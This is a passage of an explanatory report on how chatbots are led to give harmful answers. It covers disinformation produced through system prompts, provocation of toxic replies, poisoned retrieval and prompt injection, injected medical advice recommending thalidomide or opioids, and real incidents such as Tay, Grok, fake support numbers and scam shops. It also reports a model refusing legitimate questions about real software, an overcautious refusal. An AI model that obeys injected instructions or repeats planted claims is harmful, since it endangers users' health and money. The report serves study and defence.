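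In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models through their developer interfaces. They instructed each model to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, convincing and scientific tone, then asked it ten questions, each twice.

| Model | Answers containing health disinformation |
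|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 20 of 20 |
| Grok Beta | 20 of 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 of 20 |

Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. They included claims that HIV spreads through the air, that garlic can replace antibiotics and that certain diets cure cancer. The instructions also asked for invented references to reputable sources (University of South Australia, 2025). Unlike an ordinary web page with the same claims, a chatbot can adapt them to each person's question and respond to doubts.

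The attacker does not have to be a programmer. Modi and colleagues built a similar prototype with OpenAI's GPT Store tools, which let the public share customised versions of ChatGPT. They also searched the store for chatbots that already seemed to spread health disinformation. RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports a disinformation rate of 97% for the public chatbots tested. That figure does not represent the store as a whole, because the researchers were looking for harmful examples.

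People are at risk if they trust the chatbot enough to act on its answers, for example by stopping a cancer treatment. The study measured what the models wrote and did not involve patients, so it does not estimate how many people would follow the advice.

An honest organization can also end up running a harmful chatbot. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* warns that malicious instructions could enter through a compromised plug-in or through middleware, the software that connects a chatbot to other systems. The attacker would be a supplier, or someone who had broken into the supplier's software, and a clinic using the chatbot and its patients might be unaware of the attack.

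The models in the 2025 test are now old. The same research group's next study, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026), looked at a different attacker, a user who asks for disinformation to spread elsewhere. In November 2025, the researchers sent 90 requests to each of six consumer chatbots. Thirty asked for disinformation directly, and 60 presented it as role-play or fiction.

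| Chatbot | Direct requests that produced disinformation | Indirect requests that produced disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 of 30 | 58 of 60 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 of 30 | 35 of 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 of 30 | 52 of 60 |

ChatGPT and Gemini did better on direct requests than in a similar test in 2023, when both produced disinformation. Copilot did worse, because it had refused every direct request in the earlier test. Testing only one kind of request can be misleading, since Gemini would have looked perfectly safe on direct requests alone.

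These results cannot show whether ChatGPT or Claude would now resist a hostile deployer, because the researchers did not write the system prompts and used the companies' own websites and apps, which may include filters that a deployer's product lacks. Deployers who run an open model such as Llama on their own computers can also avoid the developer's filters and retrain the model to stop refusing.

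Users who bypass a chatbot's safeguards can harm other people with the responses they get. In 2026, *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that DeepSeek's models produced nearly all the medical disinformation requested.

### Harmless-looking questions that provoke abuse

Some older chatbots could turn abusive without poisoned data, hostile instructions or an offensive comment from the user. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues fed two public chatbots large samples of comments from Reddit and from a notoriously toxic politics board on 4chan. Software scored the comments and replies for toxicity. With comments from the politics board, one chatbot answered a non-toxic comment with a toxic reply in 5.2% of its exchanges, and the other did so in 2.7%. With comments from a Reddit forum about films, the figures were 0.5%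 and 0.8%.

Many of the comments that provoked abuse were questions, and many concerned politics, race or gender. The chatbots had learned from large collections of online conversation, where neutral questions on these subjects may often have received offensive answers.

Si and colleagues built an attack called ToxicBuddy by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on the non-toxic comments that had drawn toxic replies, so that it would write similar questions. They tried the new questions on three chatbots not used in the earlier measurements. Between 3.3% and 8.3% of the questions produced toxic replies, and a refined version of the attack raised this to between 4.0% and 10.7%. The attacker could prepare the questions on their own computer, with little need to experiment on the target chatbot.

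It is less clear whom the attack would harm, since in a private chat the attacker would receive most of the abuse. Weeks and colleagues raise this objection to research on provocative questions in general. The attack makes more sense when a chatbot posts in a public forum, where other people read its answers to the attacker's questions. The results from the film forum suggest that a user might also ask a similar question by chance.

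*Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots* (2023) extended the idea to longer exchanges, with an attack that steered up to 67% of conversations into toxicity. Toxic responses were harder to get from ChatGPT. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) found that some specially written prompts made it respond abusively to harmless questions, but these prompts took skill to write, and the study concluded that ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed.

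ToxicBuddy's success rates should not be applied to today's chatbots. The two chatbots that supplied its examples had roughly 90 million and 700 million parameters, and they lacked the training on human preferences that now discourages abuse. In tests by Cheruvu and colleagues, Llama 2 Chat, which had that training, gave almost no toxic replies to non-toxic inputs, even after fine-tuning on poisoned data. But those inputs came from ordinary conversations and were not chosen to provoke toxic replies. The effect is probably much weaker in current chatbots, but confirming that would require running a search like ToxicBuddy's against them.

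## How can planted web pages and documents reach users as harmful chatbot answers?

A chatbot that looks things up before answering can repeat a stranger's false claim without any change to its training. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. The sellers made up the name, so the only pages about Ulvexa are their own. The chatbot finds those pages and writes a confident answer with citations, and the parent has no obvious reason to doubt it.

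Some chatbots search a document store instead of the web. The store holds documents that an organisation has gathered, such as a hospital's guidelines or a shop's help pages. An attacker can poison the store if they can add a document to it, or if the organisation copies material from a public source such as Wikipedia or a forum.

### Retrieval and reliance

For the attack to work, the software must retrieve the planted text, and the model must then rely on it enough to repeat the claim. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured the two conditions separately. Their results fit a simple formula:

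P(claim in answer) = P(text retrieved) × P(claim in answer | text retrieved)

The last term is the chance that the claim appears in the answer if the software retrieves the planted text. In one test, the software retrieved the planted text in 60.6% of runs, and the claim appeared in 50.6% of the answers from those runs. The attack therefore succeeded in 0.606 × 0.506, or about 30.7%, of all runs.

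Many researchers skip retrieval and put the planted text directly into the model's context or search results. Their success rates therefore measure only how often the model relies on the text once it is there. An attacker on the open web would usually do worse, because the planted page must first be retrieved.

Retrieval software typically turns the question and every stored passage into vectors, then picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. This favours passages on the same subject with similar wording, whether or not they are true. Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each candidate passage and keeps the best few.

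How much a chatbot relies on a planted page depends partly on the model's training and on what else the software retrieved. A page that gives the wrong boiling point for water contradicts the training and probably every other search result, so the chatbot is less likely to repeat it than a page about Ulvexa, which contradicts neither.

### False statements and instructions

A planted page about Ulvexa could contain a false claim, such as that doctors have approved it for children, or an indirect prompt injection with instructions for the model to recommend Ulvexa and leave out any warnings.

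A falsehood works only if it is relevant to the question and plausible enough for the model to use. An instruction can be unrelated to the question, so an attacker could use one to send the parent to a fake log-in page. Attackers can also support an instruction with invented evidence.

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in a 2023 study of real applications built on language models. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, planted falsehoods instead of instructions. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved documents. Each planted document had one part that matched the question, often by repeating it, and another that supported the wrong answer. According to *TRIS* (2026), five such documents per question were enough for a success rate above 90%. Nestaas and colleagues showed in 2024 that text on a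 web page could make commercial AI search tools favour an attacker's product.

*SafeSearch* (2025) used 300 cases, including misinformation and indirect prompt injection, to test agents that run their own web searches. It found the agents highly vulnerable to unreliable search results.

### Poisoned document stores

Early tests of poisoned stores usually left out the reranker. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated several attacks with and without one. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, answered factual questions from a store that contained planted documents. The researchers had trained two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, on ordinary documents only. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

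| Planted documents | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, version that repeats the question | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, a later attack with one document per question | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |

When Yang and colleagues added a reranker, injected instructions almost stopped working. Plain disinformation was the weakest of these attacks without a reranker, but it lost the least effectiveness with one and ended up close to PoisonedRAG. The researchers explain that a reranker can detect when a question doesn't fit the text around it. They also added the question to every candidate document before reranking, which removed the advantage of documents that already repeated it. An operator who skips that step may get less protection.

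Document stores also commonly split long documents into short passages, called chunks, which can separate the part that matches the question from the part with the false answer. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives the split:

signal retention = similarity of the best chunk / similarity of the whole document

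If a document has a similarity of 0.80 to the question and its best chunk has 0.26, the retention is 0.26 / 0.80, or about 0.33. PoisonedRAG's median retention was 0.32 at the smallest chunk size tested. In these tests, rerankers reliably selected a chunk only once its retention reached about 0.70.

Both teams then designed attacks to overcome these obstacles. Nie and colleagues wrote documents whose chunks each made sense alone and contained the false answer, which raised the median retention to 0.81. Yang and colleagues had a language model write direct, authoritative answers, then changed about 1% of the text to raise its rank. They report that the attack works well even with one planted document. So a realistic document store is harder to poison than the 2024 results suggested, but still vulnerable to attackers who account for chunking and reranking.

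### A comment of 13 words

Deep-research agents run many searches for each question and write a report with citations. An attacker can't predict all those searches, but Zhang and colleagues found that the agents kept returning to the same pages. The researchers asked three open-source agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics. Sites where users post content, such as Reddit and YouTube, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions about one product comparison. An attacker could look for a page that turns up often for a topic and add a comment to it.

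The researchers used software to alter search results on the way to the agent, without posting anything online. For each topic, the software added about 13 words to the short summary of one frequently retrieved page. These words recommended something fictitious, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin.

| Agent | Retrieved the planted text | Named the fake item, when retrieved | Named the fake item, all reports |
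|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The range in the study's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports, covers only those for which the agent had retrieved the planted text.

A search summary is normally about 25 words long, so thirteen words are a large part of it. The researchers therefore also tested full Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. Although the planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, the fake item appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

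The attack's success depended on what the planted text promoted. Agents that retrieved the text named a fake roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%. The researchers suggest the model was more sceptical about an unknown cryptocurrency.

In the test closest to physical harm, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from online forums about supplements with little evidence behind them. They ran the test after forum moderators reported real attempts to manipulate chatbot answers with planted text. Co-STORM retrieved the planted text for 21.5% of the questions and named a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. If a seller gave a real powder that name, some readers might take it.

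404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, published in June 2026, linked the findings to ChatGPT and Google's AI search. But the researchers did not attack either company's products, because that would have required posting the text on the live web. They instead attacked three agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. For the commercial products, they could only count citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research, so Google's product may be more exposed to this attack.

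### Subjects with no reliable pages

Guerra and colleagues tested commercial models on the live web, using claims chosen to be harmless. They studied data voids, which are subjects with few or no reliable pages. An attacker can create one by inventing a term, or exploit one that forms when news breaks and people search before reporters have published much.

The team made up 56 claims, including one that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. They counted an attack as successful if the answer used the page's content or listed the page as a source.

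| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a domain more than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| On a new site submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| On a new site not submitted to Google | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 504 answers, 31% used or listed the planted page. Retrieval was a major obstacle, since pages on sites that had not been submitted never appeared. An attacker may therefore need to buy or take over an established domain, or get a page onto one. The page's style had no detectable effect, although a preliminary test had linked statistics and technical terms to better retrieval.

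Of the 149 answers that used or cited a page's content, only 40 included a warning, for example that the claim was unverified. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, repeated the page's content without one. Sceptical questions didn't reliably keep the page out of the answer, but they made a warning more likely, with 41% of the affected answers including one, compared with 16% for neutral questions.

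These results apply to users who already mention the attacker's term or ask about the attacker's claim. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children, without mentioning Ulvexa, would be much harder to reach. The chatbots might also be more careful with a medical claim than with one about the colour of aircraft.

An experiment in Sweden suggests that chatbots are not always careful with sources. Smithsonian Magazine reported that researchers invented an eye disease called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024. Although the lead author's made-up name translates as "lying loser", ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot presented the disease as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). The chatbots might have retrieved the papers or learned about the disease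 in training, so the case is weaker evidence about retrieval than the tests with newly published pages.

### Which models believe what they find

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested how much models rely on planted pages that are already in their search results. They asked 13 models for recommendations on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Their software replaced either the top result or the top three out of ten with planted ones. An attack counted as successful if the model recommended the attacker's product or service.

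| What the attacker planted | Average success | Most vulnerable model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary for a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One source posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A fake authority and two sources that cite it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

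The hidden instructions and the hidden evidence were in the same places on otherwise identical pages. On Gemini 3 Flash, the instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time and the evidence 18.2%, so the text's content mattered more than its being hidden. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to refuse suspicious commands but not to question fabricated evidence.

Prompt injection can still work. It often succeeded in Zendel and colleagues' tests, which placed the commands in the reviews that the agent had to compare, not in a page's hidden code.

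Apparent agreement between sources was especially persuasive. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source from the fake consensus, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same authoritative-looking source or moving the planted results up or down the list made little difference. An attacker would therefore gain more from several sites that look unrelated than from many copies of one page.

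The choice of model mattered even more. Across all six attacks, success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. Cheaper models from the same company were sometimes much more vulnerable, with rates of 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. People who use a free or low-cost service may therefore get less protection without knowing it.

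Even the low rates depend on the task. Chen and colleagues also asked which add-on to install for an AI agent that handles jobs such as payroll or trading. Three planted sources recommended an add-on that didn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases, although it had resisted nearly all the attacks in the main test. A user who followed such advice could run an attacker's program.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the fake add-on, but it also rejected legitimate software. When the researchers planted nothing, it refused to give a useful answer to any of ten questions about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real agent. In eight answers, it denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were genuine.

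### Injected instructions in medical consultations

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025) reports the most dangerous recommendations. The study simulated consultations between patients and three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Software added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment. In the more extreme cases, the instructions came with invented research reviews or clinical guidelines.

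| Simulated patient | What the attack promoted | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, high blood pressure, or an infection in pregnancy | Red ginseng | Moderate |
| Cancer treatment, or blood in the stool | Red ginseng | High |
| Severe cough, with or without fever | Oxycodone, an opioid | High |
| Tension headache, or dental pain | Oxycodone | Extremely high |
| Depression, already taking a monoamine oxidase inhibitor | Meperidine, an opioid that interacts dangerously with that drug | Extremely high |
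| Nausea in pregnancy | Thalidomide | Extremely high |
| Pregnancy, with false claims about safety | Methotrexate and ginseng | Extremely high |

Each model went through each of the 12 scenarios three times with the attack and three times without it. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 consultations (94.4%) with the attack and in 4 of 108 without it. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did so in every attacked consultation, and Claude in 30 of 36. In 69% of the attacked consultations, the unsafe recommendation persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

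Thalidomide and methotrexate can cause severe birth defects. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini recommended thalidomide to the pregnant patient in all six attempts, while Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times. The study reports 33 successes in 36 trials at the highest level of harm and 42 in 45 at the level below, but it seems to have swapped these two results, judging by its list of scenarios.

In October 2025, the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario with larger models and a refined attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Without the attack, none of them recommended it. Five attempts per model are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show that the larger models were also vulnerable.

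The instructions were in the patient's own message, as they might be if a malicious browser extension had altered it before it was sent, rather than in a web page or stored document. There is good reason for a model to give its user's words more weight than a stranger's page, so the 94.4% rate is not an estimate for planted pages. It shows what a model may recommend once it accepts an injected instruction and the false evidence that comes with it. Chen and colleagues found that instructions hidden in web pages rarely reached that stage.

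### Chatbots and readers of search results

Guerra and colleagues argue that a chatbot's answer hides warning signs that a person would see on a page of search results. If a search for Ulvexa brings up only blogs and obscure forums, the lack of a reputable source is a reason for doubt. A chatbot turns the same pages into fluent paragraphs, and in most cases it added no warning. It may also read text in a page's code that visitors don't see, although hidden text seldom worked in Chen and colleagues' tests.

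A chatbot can also be more careful than a person. After noting that planted results might be coordinated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered from the remaining ones. A person who opened only the top result could not have noticed the pattern.

Ordinary search results have misled people too. Guerra and colleagues recount an earlier study by Golebiewski and boyd of the man who murdered nine people at a South Carolina church in 2015. Before the attack, he had searched for a phrase about crime. White nationalists had filled the results with their own pages, which drew him further into their ideas.

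None of these experiments compared chatbots with human readers directly. A fair test would give some people the planted search results and others a chatbot's answer based on the same results, then compare what each group believed. The outcome would probably depend on the chatbot, since success rates ranged from zero to almost a third across models that received the same planted pages.

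## What attacks have been seen outside the laboratory, and what harm did they do?

A complete report of a real attack would show that someone set out to change a system's output, that the system produced harmful output, that the attacker's work caused it, and that a person was hurt. Very few public reports establish all four. Unlike an experimenter, who knows who planted the material and why, an investigator usually starts with either a suspicious answer or a collection of planted pages and has to connect one to the other.

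### Tay and Grok

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after it had posted racist and sexist abuse and praised Hitler. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was. Users got some of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, so those posts do not show data poisoning, although people often cite Tay as a case of it. Tay composed other offensive posts itself, and it is unclear how much of that came from what users had taught it. Tay also abused real people, including the video-game developer Zoë Quinn, whom it named.

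Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on X. On 14 May 2025, it began inserting remarks about a supposed genocide of white people in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation early that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Users had asked only ordinary questions, so if xAI's account is right, the attack came from someone with access to the company's software.

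The second incident, on 8 July 2025, had more than one cause. Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. The update was live for about 16 hours and restored old instructions that told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. Musk added that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Some users took advantage of this by asking for violent material about Will Stancil, a political commentator in Minnesota, and Grok wrote graphic descriptions of sexual assault on him and advice on breaking into his home.

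The posts about Stancil clearly count as harmful response generation, because users deliberately sought them and they threatened a real person. The other July posts are harder to classify. xAI says it did not intend the effect of its update, and some of the users whose posts Grok echoed may not have been trying to manipulate it. Grok's posts were public, but only xAI has records of its internal changes, so the explanation of both incidents depends on the company's own account.

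Limits on what users can teach a chatbot or ask it to do might have prevented much of the damage from Tay and the abuse of Stancil, but they would not have prevented the May 2025 incident, because the person responsible could edit the chatbot's instructions directly.

### False support numbers

Fraudsters have placed fake customer-service numbers in ordinary search results for years. In December 2025, the AI security company Aurascape described what it believed was the first real campaign to get such numbers into the answers of AI systems. The attackers published pages with false airline support and reservation numbers on hacked government and university websites and elsewhere. They used no prompt injection or jailbreak. Gizmodo reported that the numbers appeared in answers from Perplexity and in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

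In September 2026, Vigilance Security published a larger investigation by the Israeli researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, who called the attack campaign "Dark Sourcery". According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), the attackers mass-produce posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages, written to rank well in search engines and AI systems. ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews then sometimes present a fraudulent number or link as a real company's own, even though the attackers did not break into the models.

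Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 brands. The targets included the airlines Delta, Lufthansa and Emirates, the travel sites Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Thousands of new posts appeared each day on government, academic and social media sites. Removing a post did not always help, because AI systems could still find archived copies.

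The attackers targeted 374 brands, but that figure does not show how many of them a chatbot gave out a false number for, or how often. OpenAI closed the researchers' report because the results could not be reproduced consistently, since a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. This variation makes an attack harder to measure, but a false number that appears in one answer out of fifty can still reach many customers of a large airline.

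A customer who calls one of these numbers reaches a professional-sounding call centre. Globes says the staff offer to help with genuine tasks but charge far more than the official price. NEWSru.co.il adds that they may ask for bank card details. A traveller who is overcharged but gets the requested flight change may never realise that the agent was a fraud. Neither news report gives the number of victims or how much they lost in total.

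*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes what happened to one traveller, Marcia Hannon, who needed to change flights for a group of six people in their seventies and eighties. The number on their Swiss International Air Lines tickets was disconnected, and after more than an hour she had not moved up the queue for the airline's online chat. She searched Google and called the number it displayed. The man who answered offered to change the tickets and refund the old ones, then sent a card authorisation form with the airline's logo. Hannon signed it, and a merchant with no connection to Swiss tried to charge her American Express card $4,500. American Express flagged the charge before it went through.

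The number in this case was fraudulent, and the caller nearly lost $4,500. It is unclear whether an AI system supplied the number, because Hannon could have found it in Google's ordinary results. Couch-Friedman, a consumer advocate, says that AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode present scam numbers as official ones, and that she regularly helps travellers who lost thousands of dollars after calling a false number that Google recommended. Her experience is good evidence that people lose money to false numbers on Google, but not that those numbers came from AI answers rather than other results. Banks and card companies sometimes refund the customer and take the loss themselves, although she finds that they do so less often than before.

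Her account of the method closely matches what the two investigations found. Fraudsters break into the websites of universities, charities, museums and public bodies and publish PDF files there. Search software finds the files, but the sites' administrators may not notice them. It is therefore reasonably certain that people are planting numbers on purpose.

A chatbot that gives a single wrong phone number may have invented it or copied an outdated one, without any attack. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, suggests that such errors are common. To prove an attack, an investigator would need to find a planted page with the same number, show that the chatbot had used it, and establish who answers the phone.

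### Fake log-in pages

A false link can cause the same kind of harm as a false number. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a June 2026 test in which the security company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about using the online services of large banks and shops, such as how to access an account. About 49 of the 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a malicious link. Perplexity returned the largest number of malicious results.

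In one case, the first link in Copilot's answer led to an imitation of the Wells Fargo log-in page. Another AI search answer recommended a fake shop when Netcraft asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store chain. A customer who entered a password or card number on either site could have given it to a criminal.

The answers contained 20,706 links, about seven each, and 0.28% of the links were malicious. A user who receives a malicious link therefore usually sees harmless ones beside it, and the risk depends on which one they click. If a million people each asked a similar question and 1.7% received a malicious link, about 17,000 people would see one, but Netcraft did not measure how many would click it or enter their details.

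The 2026 figure is much lower than the one from Netcraft's 2025 work because it counts only links to live malicious sites, so the two should not be compared directly. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* reported that a third of the log-in links OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave in Netcraft's test were wrong. Most of those links led to addresses that nobody had registered or that held no real website, and they became dangerous only if a criminal registered the address and put a fake page there. The 2025 work did include one link to a live malicious site, a phishing page that Perplexity gave as its first source for the Wells Fargo log-in.

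Netcraft attributes the newer problem to retrieval from the live web and expects criminals to tailor more pages to AI search. It cites research from Fudan University in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search-engine manipulation, while methods designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. But Netcraft also says AI search sometimes recommends basic phishing sites. Some of the 49 answers may therefore come from ordinary phishing sites, which are not attacks on the chatbot because they were not aimed at AI systems.

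### Scam shops in shopping advice

In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found copies of the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, in ChatGPT's shopping answers. The fake sites offered discounts of up to 80%, took payment details and delivered nothing, according to *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026). Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that somebody might have "poisoned" the model with fake pages. Android Authority said the fraudsters had exploited Russell & Bromley's disappearance as an independent retailer. A simpler explanation, then, could be that shoppers who ask for a retailer that no longer trades independently may get whichever site still uses its name.

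Podqi, a commercial vendor, tested the problem more widely by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands, from small labels to well-known ones such as Lululemon and Birkenstock. The questions included where to buy the brand, whether it shipped abroad and what its regional websites were. The Verge reported the results in November 2026, and *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises them.

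| Chatbot | Answers that included a risky shop |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |

Podqi counted a shop as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, used the name of a defunct one or sold imitation products. One such shop may send a buyer a poor copy of a shoe, while another may send nothing and may also steal the card number. Because the percentages combine these harms, they do not show how many answers could have led to theft.

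The chatbots rarely warned people about these shops. Of the answers that included a risky shop, 57% recommended buying from it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. Counting risky links alone would therefore mix recommendations with warnings. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that included a risky shop.

A risky shop in a chatbot's answer does not prove that anyone attacked the chatbot. The shop may have been built for people who use ordinary search engines, and the chatbot may have retrieved it too. Landymore reports that the problem was worst for smaller brands and for some questions, such as those about regional websites. This could happen without an attack on the chatbot, because a small brand may have no website for a particular country, which leaves a data void. But a deliberate attacker would also find these brands easiest to exploit.

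Another reason for caution is that Podqi is a vendor, and vendors can gain customers from publicity about a problem. So can Netcraft, Aurascape and other security companies that report these threats. Their examples are still useful, especially when other people can check the links, but the overall rates they report depend on which brands and questions they chose.

The cause is much clearer in one harmless experiment. In February 2026, a BBC journalist published a page on his own website claiming that he was a champion hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Several AI search products repeated the claim. He had invented it, so there was little doubt that the answers came from his page.

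### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Unlike a false page, which affects an answer only when the software retrieves it, a planted memory can affect later conversations on other subjects. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant such memories through buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" on their websites. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The visitor expects a request to summarize the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

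The assistant receives this instruction as part of the user's own message, so a model that correctly ignores every command hidden in a web page might still follow it. The user may have forgotten about the button by the time the saved instruction affects an answer.

Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All came from real businesses, not criminals. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security company. Some prompts inserted a full advertisement, including a list of product features. Free software makes the buttons easy to add to a website, and its promoters say it increases a site's presence in AI memory.

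These figures measure attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the instructions or how many later answers changed. It says the success of such prompts varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

The harm is also hypothetical so far. Microsoft imagines a business owner who loses the firm's reserves after an assistant plays down the risks of cryptocurrency, and a parent whose assistant says an online game is safe without mentioning that it exposes children to adult content. Both are possible, but an instruction to favour a competent accounting firm might hurt only its competitors. The researchers also point out that an assistant that trusts a whole site may trust a stranger's false claim in its comments or forums, even if the company that runs the site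 is honest.

### Phishing mail from a real support address

Some customer-service chatbots can take actions as well as answer questions. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes one that sent a phishing email from the company's real support address. De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, presented the finding at the DEF CON 34 security conference.

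The chatbot could email customers a copy of their conversation and continue it by email. It did not properly check who had sent an incoming message, so De Ceukelaire was able to impersonate a chosen recipient. He then used a simple instruction to make the chatbot send that person a message he had designed. Heaton (2026) explains in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* that the message would look as trustworthy as the company's other emails because it came from the company's address.

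The recipient of such an email might never have used the chatbot, whereas a false support number reaches people who have asked for help. The attack also depends on an ordinary security flaw. The email system accepted a false identity before the model wrote anything, so a better language model would not necessarily have prevented the attack.

De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards over a few weekends for reporting this and other flaws, so at least some companies took his reports seriously. But Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say that most security teams would not treat misuse of a transcript feature as urgent on its own. The test showed that a working product could send the phishing message, but it was a researcher's demonstration with no known victim.

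The same work included a planted comment on a company's community forum. The comment mentioned a nonexistent discount code, and the company's support chatbot later collected it along with the official help pages. When a customer asked about discounts, the chatbot could cite the comment as a source, and the staff who monitored the chatbot saw a citation that looked like any other internal document. A false discount code mostly wastes a customer's time, but a false refund number planted in the same forum could cost them money.

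### The Pravda network

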